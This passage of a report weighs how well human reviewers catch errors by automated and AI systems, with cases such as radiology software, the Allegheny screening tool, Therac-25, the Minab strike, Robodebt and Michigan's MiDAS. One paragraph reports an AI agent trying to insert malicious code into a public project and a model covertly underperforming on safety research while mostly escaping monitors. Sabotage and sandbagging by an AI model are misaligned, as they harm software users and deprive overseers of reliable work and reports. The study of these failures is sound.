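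Scores on planted images also overstate how well officers perform. Officers found 79% of the items in covert tests, which was lower than their average score on planted images. Some planted images look artificial, but this explains little of the difference. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. It estimates that removing these flaws would raise the share of planted threats that officers miss from 11.7% to only 12.8%.

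Scoring an individual officer fairly takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues advise that if a score has consequences for an individual, at least 80% of the variation between officers' scores should reflect real differences rather than chance. Reaching that level took an average of 214 planted images per officer. If the same number applied to a clerk who reviews 100 AI proposals a day, three of them with planted errors, the office would need about 71 working days to judge that clerk fairly. It could assess the team as a whole much sooner.

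The airport data do not establish that planting threats makes officers better at finding them. Scores rose over the four years, but officers may have become familiar with the images, and the study had no comparison group that worked without planted threats. The data also do not record false alarms, so an officer who stopped every bag would get a perfect score.

An organisation that plants errors in AI outputs therefore also has to measure how often reviewers override correct outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but also with 10% of the AI's correct outputs. Overriding the AI whenever they disagreed would have improved accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

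A benefits office would also have to invent the errors it plants, so it could test only for mistakes it has thought of. A clerk might reliably notice wages from the wrong month and still miss a fault nobody in the office has imagined. The office must also remove each planted refusal before it reaches a claimant.

### What overseers want from the job

Even a well-designed screen won't help much if the reviewer is bored. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what had gone wrong and built paper models of a better screen.

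Many reviewers had tried to check every answer the AI had marked, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or to make sure that it had treated borderline answers fairly. They wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its marks, to contribute something meaningful, and to be able to talk to colleagues.

The researchers combined these wishes with an established theory of what makes work satisfying and drew up 12 considerations for designers. The theory holds that good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and some freedom, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

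Concentrating on known weaknesses and borderline answers resembles DeepMind's routing, except that the reviewer chooses the cases. But some participants liked to choose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, and there is no reason to expect the AI's mistakes to be in those answers. The workshops collected people's experiences and ideas, and did not test whether the new screens would help anyone catch more errors. Even so, managers decide to allow 15 seconds per answer, and a different screen would do little to make up for the lack of time.

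### Mistakes that the AI makes confidently

When only the AI's low-confidence answers go to human reviewers, they cannot catch its high-confidence errors. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 low-confidence sentences, and the other 125 or so were among high-confidence sentences that nobody would have reviewed. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

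This happens because the AI's confidence measures how well its answers agree. If the fact-checker relies on the same misleading web page in every run, it will report high confidence in a wrong answer. About one in 13 of the AI's confident verdicts was wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain seven or eight errors on average. A more accurate system would need larger samples.

An assistant built on the same model as the system, or trained on similar data, may share its mistakes. The traffic-light trial did not test the hardest version of this problem, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. GPT-5.1, one of the three models used to set the colour of the light, may easily have detected mistakes that it would not have made. When ChatGPT-5.1 makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may rate it as correct, and the other two models may have learned the same error. A green light would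 then make the doctor more confident in bad advice. To test this, researchers would need a collection of mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own.

### When the reviewer knows less than the machine

Routing also stops helping when we can't identify cases in which people do better than the model. DeepMind's fact-checker used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. With a newer model, people might do better on fewer sentences, or on none.

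A reviewer can often judge whether a quoted passage supports a claim without being an expert on the subject. When a medical tool responds to patterns no clinician can see, the reviewer has no comparable evidence to read.

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain useful because AI may keep unexpected weaknesses, and a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the checking. They also argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues disputes this last point. People give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answers when asked a more general question. For example, a clerk may refuse one late claim, excuse a similar one an hour later, and then agree that the office should treat both alike. A single decision may therefore be a poor guide to the clerk's preferences.

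Testing whether review works also becomes harder. All these experiments needed correct answers that the researchers could establish independently. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such answers will be harder to obtain when experts can no longer judge the AI's work reliably.

### Beyond a single session

None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary work. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the traffic-light trial was planned as a single 75-minute session. Most of DeepMind's raters worked for an hour or two at a time.

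DeepMind's repeated rounds suggest that human review could get better over time as well as worse. On the full set of sentences, unassisted raters' individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, probably because of practice, although the mix of people may also have changed. That gain is larger than the combined system's gain over the AI alone. It supports keeping experienced reviewers and letting them practise, instead of replacing them with temporary staff.

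But if green lights are almost always right, doctors may learn to stop reading green advice closely. This would give them more time for the red cases, but they would miss more of the errors that all three models had approved. A hospital could check for this by planting some of its test errors under green lights.

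## What human reviewers caught and missed in systems in use

Workplace records cover the months of ordinary work that experiments leave out, but they seldom show which of the machine's outputs were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers could identify the wrong outputs because of a software fault.

### Risk scores with pieces missing

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call screeners decide which reports a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that condenses hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. If the score for placement is 18 or higher, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

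The tool miscalculated some of these scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real entries, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on about 11,800 calls to work out the scores the screeners should have seen and compare them with what the screeners did.

The screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they sent almost 60% of the calls for investigation, but only about 30% of the other calls in that range. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

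The most encouraging results came from the most serious cases, in which the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory. Screeners ordered investigations in these cases about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The reviewers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. Below the top range, they treated calls with these scores much like calls with correct ones. Among the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, they closed 43% of those wrongly given that label without investigating them, compared with 34% of the whole group.

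Those two rates would look poor under the break-even formula, but the formula only works when there is a right answer, and even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. The county did not expect screeners to follow the score every time. A screener who closed a call with a correct score of 19 because a social worker had investigated the same family a few weeks earlier would not be making an error.

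### What the screeners knew

Besides the score, the screeners had the caller's description of what was happening, which the tool did not use. They could also open the county's records, which still contained the family history that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. They had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

The tool gave screeners a score without reasons, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think may have helped. If the tool had also listed the information behind the score, screeners might have spotted the false zeros, but they might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

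The screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but the kinds of calls they chose changed. They investigated 71% of calls that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58%. The share of investigations that ended without the family receiving services fell from 63% to 56%. This comparison has no control group, so something else may have changed too, but it suggests that the county's decisions improved even while the tool was faulty.

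The paper implies that the screeners never worked out that the tool was misreading the records. They probably formed their own view of each family and gave the score limited weight, which protects against a wrong score whether or not anyone realises it is wrong. In the terms of the Dagstuhl framework, the real-time layer corrected many individual cases without alerting the systemic layer to their common cause.

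Green treats Allegheny County as an exception to his claim that people oversee algorithms badly, but the result may not generalise. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, so they could not vary the screeners' training or access to records to see which mattered. They also wonder whether screeners hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, since they would never have practised without a score.

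### Radiologists who disagreed with the software

The 32,000 scans in the World Economic Forum's article about Diana come from Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. Its researchers studied Aidoc software that looks for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the arteries of the lungs) and published their results in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the software and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. Chest specialists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist 88.7% of the time.

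The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct roughly what happened:

| Software | Radiologist | Scans | Result of the specialists' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | No clot | about 190 | Radiologist right in 85.6% |
| No clot | Clot | about 520 | Radiologist right in 89.8% |
| Same answer as the radiologist | Same answer as the software | about 31,800 | Not part of the review |

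The radiologists found about 470 clots that the software had missed and correctly rejected about 160 of its false alarms. They were wrong in about 80 of the disagreements. Their final reports were therefore right on about 550 more scans than the software's answers.

The catch rate, however, depends on the number of errors in the last row, which the specialists never reviewed. If there were none, the radiologists would have corrected all of the roughly 630 errors the software made, a catch rate of 100%. If the software and the radiologists had both made another 630 errors, the catch rate would be 50%. The radiologists would be right in 88.7% of disagreements in both cases.

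Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who presented the research, says that radiologists working with the software detected 99.2% of clots. This more impressive figure has the same problem, as it seems to leave out any clot that neither the radiologists nor the software found. The table implies that they found some 3,100 clots between them, including about 27 that the software found and the radiologists had missed. That gives a detection rate of about 99.1%, almost exactly her figure.

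There is also some uncertainty about how often radiologists were right when they disagreed with the software. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* described the result the team had reported at a 2024 conference, where the figure was 77%. Even at that rate, radiologists corrected more than three errors for each one they made. Goldberg-Stein told Carey that this was not a study of diagnostic accuracy. The radiologists had seen the software's output, so the researchers could not fully measure how it influenced their diagnoses.

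Like the screeners, these radiologists did more than approve a finished decision. They had to report on every scan, including those the software had marked as clear. If they had looked only at the flagged scans, they would not have found the 470 clots that the software missed.

### Why fewer overrides may be good or bad news

Radiologists' behaviour can change a great deal as they get used to a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an academic health system that introduced similar clot-detection software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue, shows a bright orange alert and highlights the suspicious area. The researchers linked the software's results to the radiologists' diagnoses on 117,063 scans.

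In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the figure then stayed about the same. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of its negative results throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. The radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun to defer to the software. The rejection rate alone doesn't show which is correct. Suppose the software flags 1,000 scans and 120 of the flags are false. Radiologists who reject 300 flags must be dismissing at least 180 real clots, so a fall from 300 rejections to 120 could be a great improvement. If 300 of the flags are false, all 300 rejections could have been correct, and the same fall would let at least 180 false alarms through.

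Individual radiologists also varied widely around this average. Some rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them, and experience did not clearly explain the difference. If they were reading similar scans with the same version of the software, they cannot all have been judging its flags well.

The researchers could also see how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to look at it. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the flagged clots. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely looked (8% of alerts) and among those who looked most often (45%), so a manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell these two groups apart. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked were bypassing the software and those who looked most often were checking it closely.

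Later scans could show whether the radiologist or the software had been right, but fewer than 4% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not detect, neither a radiologist nor the software found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. This could mean that the first diagnosis was wrong, or that treatment had cleared the clot in the meantime. Patients' death rates did not noticeably change after the software was introduced, even though the average radiologist was reading nearly twice as many of these scans a month. That is reassuring, but a few dozen missed clots might not noticeably change the death rate.

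### The message that usually meant nothing

The Therac-25, the radiation therapy machine that Elish discusses, contained no AI, but its history is one of the clearest examples of people learning to disregard a warning. The standard account, a 1993 investigation by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, describes six massive overdoses in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987.

The machine often stopped during treatment and displayed the word "malfunction" with a number that the operator's manual did not explain. After most of these faults, the operator could continue by pressing P for "proceed". On some days one clinic had about 40 interruptions because of a low dose rate, and none harmed patients. One operator later testified that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

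In July 1985 a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped a few seconds into a treatment and indicated that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P to continue, as usual, and it stopped again. This happened several times until the machine would no longer resume, by which time the patient had received a huge overdose.

The following March, an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was far too low, and pressed P to proceed. The first burst had already burned the patient, and the second hit him as he tried to get off the table. The operator couldn't see or hear him from the control room because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken that day. He died five months later.

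Less than a month later, the same operator saw the same message while treating another man. This time the intercom worked, so she heard him cry out and went straight to him, but he too had already received a fatal dose. She then helped the hospital's physicist reproduce the fault, which appeared when an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. The manufacturer's engineers had failed to reproduce it after the first accident.

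The operators had seen the machine stop many times without consequences, and its display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. They could stop the treatment at any moment, but they could not see or hear the patient and had no other sign that they should, so it would be unfair to call them careless. When the operator in Tyler got independent information, she acted on it at once and helped to find the cause.

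### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports count 123 children.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* traces how the American record of the site fell out of date. By 2017 satellite images showed walls between the school and the base, and separate entrances. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff looked at the building again in later years, but nobody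 updated the database.

The most detailed explanation comes from officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to Bloomberg, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises their account. The order for an overwhelming first assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left less time to check each one. The military had also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets. They expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

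Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Palantir denies it was responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software failed. But a source told Bloomberg that the company built tools after the strike to recheck the intelligence behind a target.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said that human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or had failed to record the school in the database. They said AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can compare far more images and documents. Even an internet search could have turned up the school.

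The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. Iran blames the United States and says the military use of AI increases the risk of miscalculation and civilian deaths. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab school strike was a war crime, which the US government denies. The Trump administration has not publicly taken responsibility, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

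These accounts overlap more than their headlines suggest. All the American ones start with a record that people had failed to correct, but they differ on whether the software then made matters worse. If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, Maven did so without malfunctioning, because some staff assumed that the intelligence was current when Maven did not flag a problem. This would be an error of omission by people who believed that the software was doing a check that, according to its maker, it was not responsible for.

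The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the account of its investigation rests on anonymous officials. Nobody has shown that Maven picked out the school by itself or that it malfunctioned. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, and could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

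It is also uncertain how much a longer review would have helped. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time military staff have to review such targets is "exceedingly small". But the label in the database was wrong, so more time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check another source.

### Developers who oversee coding agents

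People who oversee AI agents that write software face a different difficulty, because they often have more information than they can read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people who use coding agents at work, 12 of them daily, to find out what developers do about this.

The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting the agent's rules and limits before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing what it produced. Laws and experiments mostly concern watching and reviewing, but these developers also exercised control before there was any output to approve. Agreeing a plan also gives a developer something to compare the result with. If the plan was to change one function and the agent has edited 30 files, something has probably gone wrong.

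The developers found it hard to review an agent's code and relied on tests instead, a shortcut that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe. Tests are a reasonable source of independent evidence, and fatigue doesn't affect them. But Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' repairs that passed the tests but did not work properly. The risk is probably greater if the same agent wrote the tests, since the same misreading of the task could affect both the code and the tests.

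Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This is understandable when a mistake is easy to undo, but more worrying when an agent can erase a company's database, which, according to the paper, has already happened.

The interviews record what developers say they do, so they can't be used to work out what share of errors developers catch. All three authors and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Passi also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so the interviews and that paper's account of tired developers are not fully independent evidence. The researchers chose experienced people in well-resourced organisations and expect others to find the job harder.

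In July 2026, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer recognised the code and refused to approve it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Also in 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that its GPT-6 Astra model was doing poor work on safety research, though the company's monitors mostly did not flag it, according to a November report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

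### Why some reviewers caught more than others

The table compares the main cases on four conditions that could explain why some reviewers did better than others.

| Reviewers | Information apart from the machine's answer | Time | Authority | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare screeners | The phone call and the original records | Enough to open the records | Could override, but needed approval for the highest scores | Social workers' findings, if screeners heard of them |
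| Northwell's radiologists | The scan itself | Enough to report on every scan | Wrote the final report | Specialists reviewed disagreements |
| Therac-25 operators | The patient, when the monitor and intercom worked | Enough | Could stop the treatment | Frequent interruptions that did no harm |
| Staff who checked the Minab target | Existed, but not in the targeting database | Short, according to officials | Final decision, according to Central Command | None before the strike |
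| Developers with coding agents | The plan, the code and the tests | Too little to read everything | Could reject the work | Failed tests and later bugs |

Authority explains little about why some reviewers caught errors and others missed them. The Therac-25 operators, the American military staff and the officials in Australia's Robodebt scheme all had the formal power to stop. The child-welfare screeners had less freedom than any of them when a score was very high, but they still closed 43% of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. Reviewers need the power to say no, but it achieves little if they have no way of knowing when to use it.

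Whether reviewers had information independent of the system fits the pattern much better. The screeners and radiologists worked from the original records and images, so an error in the software's answer did not necessarily affect what they saw. In Hamilton and Tyler, the machine gave the operators a false dose reading along with the error message. In Minab, the wrong label was in the database that both people and software relied on. HMRC's temporary staff were in a similar position after the payroll check moved to the end of the process.

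Reviewers need the information on their screen, or the time and habit of looking for it. The analyst's note of 2019 shows that having it somewhere in the organisation is not enough. Time probably matters mainly because it lets reviewers look for information. The screeners could open a family's records because the job allowed for it. Developers who can't read all of an agent's code rely on the tests, and may miss whatever the tests do not cover.

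Misleading feedback can do harm. The Therac-25 operators learned from repeated harmless interruptions that pressing P was safe, but eventually it caused harm. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Northwell checked at least the cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed. A hospital could also check a random sample of the scans on which they agree, to find some of the clots that both missed.

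A handful of cases involving different people, machines and stakes cannot prove that independent information was the cause. The screeners and radiologists were also trained to make the whole decision themselves, which may have mattered as much as the records and scans. But the explanation is consistent with the fact-checking experiments, in which people who saw both the AI's evidence and its verdict relied on it too much, while those who saw only the evidence did not.

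### Catches that leave no trace

Accident records make reviewers look worse than they are, because the records include the errors reviewers missed but not those they caught. Military lawyers examine American target lists, and experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have been taken off the list. When that happens, there is no investigation and usually no news story. An operator who stops a machine at the right moment may only mention it to a colleague.

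We know that reviewers in Allegheny County caught errors only because officials disclosed the fault and let researchers study it. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are fairly common but that organisations are rarely open about them. Reviewers elsewhere may have corrected many similar faults and failed to correct many others.

Suppose one target list includes 20 schools by mistake, and reviewers remove 19 of them. Another list includes one school by mistake, and a second group of reviewers misses it. The first group's catch rate is 95% and the second's is zero, but missiles destroy one school in each case, and reports of the two strikes could be almost identical. To tell the two groups apart, an investigator would need to know which targets the reviewers had removed, and why.

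## Whether response after failure finds the errors and repairs the harm

Reviewers' successes often go unrecorded, but a large failure usually leads to an inquiry, an audit or a court case. The resulting records can be used to test the response view by its own standards: how long an error lasted, who found it, and how many of the people it harmed got their money back.

Two of the best-documented failures are Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, and a fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency. Robodebt used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but it is still relevant because people sent a false debt have to complain, appeal or sue in the same way whatever kind of software produced it. A fixed rule should be easier to investigate than an AI model, since anyone who reads it can see what it does.

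### What Robodebt automated

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. From 2004 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people reported with tax office records. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious, and could require employers to supply wage records.

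Robodebt removed most of this work. The software sent a letter about the discrepancy, and the recipient had to explain it online, sometimes with payslips several years old. The department stopped asking employers. If the recipient didn't reply or left gaps, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt from the result. The department expected to do about 783,000 of these reviews in 2016–17.

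Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady wages. Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits. If the tax record doesn't show when the job ended, the software spreads the wages evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. The person then appears to have earned and hidden A$500 in every fortnight of unemployment.

Staff had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement, according to an extract from the later public inquiry on Self-Employed Australia's website. The new aim, in the extract's words, was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" at the department. This suggests less human review than in the EDPS's account, in which staff processed notices without a proper check. The EDPS's account may fit the first year best, when officers applied the new method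 by hand to about 100,000 cases. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that full automation began in September 2016 and that by Christmas the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week.

### Four years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services identified its main problem, advising that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved the next year didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. This history comes from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment that draws heavily on the inquiry.

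The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the system between November 2016 and January 2017. The department counted complaints equal to less than 1% of the letters it had sent, but it left out many requests for reassessment. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms C, asked for a reassessment of a A$4,386 debt in November 2016. A debt collector demanded the full amount in December. In January, after the Ombudsman had taken up her case, the department recalculated the debt by hand and reduced it to A$508.

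Glenn recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. According to Beach, the inquiry later found that officials had used deception to obtain an Ombudsman's report on the scheme. In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that the department had made "significant progress" on the recommendations. The department had improved the letters but was still averaging people's income.

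People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could have a debt overturned. The tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry, recommended that officials identify tribunal rulings with wider legal significance and show them to senior staff. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings, so that a lawyer representing one client could find out that others had already won.

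A court case finally stopped the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid represented Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized to pay a debt of A$2,754. She hadn't known about the debt because the letters had gone to an old address. In November 2019, a week after her lawyers filed their legal arguments, news reports revealed that the department would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. Six days later the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

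Containment therefore took more than four years. The Royal Commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, nearly three years before containment. Lawyers, recipients and a tribunal all noticed the error, whereas proponents of the response view usually worry about errors that nobody notices. None of them could switch the system off, and the people who could had promised the government large savings. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner's dismay that neither the Ombudsman nor the tribunal presented "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance".

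### Refunds, then two settlements

After the government conceded, it returned most of the money fairly quickly. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to cancel the debts and refund the payments. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it had refunded A$707.9 million, or 94% of the amount collected, by the time it settled the class action.

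That settlement added A$112 million, mainly for the time people had gone without their money. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, it came to roughly A$260 for each of the 394,000 people who qualified. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers reopened the case, alleging that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. A proper investigation led to more than four times as much compensation as the first settlement, though the refunds had come without one.

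Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027. Individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

This time people also had to register, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned them. About 125,000 registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Even if all of them had received unlawful debts, they would be only 29% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. One objector to the settlement pointed out that many victims were marginalised and unlikely to realise that they needed to register.

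### Michigan's investigators

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who sums up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." Michigan had a human in the loop for more than a third of the cases it later reviewed.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS decided some cases automatically and referred others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined every unappealed fraud finding from that period and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

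| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators may have prevented many errors, although the computer may also have sent them stronger cases. They still left nearly 10,000 findings that the agency could not defend. Their catch rate is unknown because the table includes only people who were penalised and omits anyone an investigator cleared.

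Halfway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that in 72% of the reversals among the investigators' cases, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had been working while claiming benefits (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). This error, which is very close to Robodebt's, helps to explain the investigators' mistakes, because an investigator who accepted the averaged figure would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer, however carefully they read the file. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant.

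A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. The agency says that in most cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They may have had to repay the benefits, but should not have been charged a fraud penalty.

Much of the pressure on the agency came from outsiders. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes the station's year of reports on innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but people already penalised still had to wait. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first check of some of the computer's findings had found 93% of them wrong, and a member of Congress demanded a review of all the findings. The agency finished its review in August 2017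 and refunded $20.8 million.

The review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed, while appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period. Even if all those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about one in ten of the wrong findings. Poor notices were partly responsible. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the notices had kept people from appealing in time.

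This is good evidence for one part of the response view. An organisation that searches its own records can help far more people than one that waits for them to come forward. But Michigan began its search only after the system had been running for almost two years, and took another two years to finish it.

Compensation beyond the refunds reached fewer people. A lawsuit that began in 2015 ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that only 8,205 people were eligible, because the state's Supreme Court had excluded anyone whose money the agency first took before 9 March 2015. Only 3,206 of the eligible people filed claims. One of their lawyers said each claimant would receive more than the agency had seized from them.

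### How much an appeal system repairs

Appeals are the easiest part of a response to measure. If *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *w* the share of them who win, the share of wrong refusals that appeals repair is

$$a \times w.$$

Suppose 10% of wrongly refused people appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed. Out of 1,000 wrongly refused people, 100 appeal, 80 win and 920 are left with the wrong decision. Doubling the number of appeals at the same success rate would help 80 more people, whereas flawless appeal judges would help only 20 more.

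Figures from American health insurance are similar, but on a much larger scale. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. The plans require advance approval for certain treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

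Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000. KFF says insurers use AI to review requests but doesn't give the share of denials that involved AI. The data are evidence about appeals in general, whether a person or an AI made the original decision.

Insurers overturned about four in five of the denials that people appealed, but the share of all denials that were wrong may be different. If the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed were as weak as the others, insurers would have overturned another 2.9 million on appeal. If people had already appealed every denial worth appealing, that number would be zero. It is probably somewhere in between, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but some will be too ill or discouraged to do so. KFF also points out that insurers may overturn a denial because the original request lacked a document, in which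 case the first decision may have been reasonable.

The rates also vary too much between insurers to be a simple measure of error. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of denials, while CVS's appealed 19.9%. Kaiser overturned 51% of appealed denials, and Centene overturned 95.5%. A high overturn rate could mean an insurer denies too many requests or is unusually willing to correct itself. An auditor could find out by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, much as Michigan re-examined its fraud findings.

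### What a slow response costs

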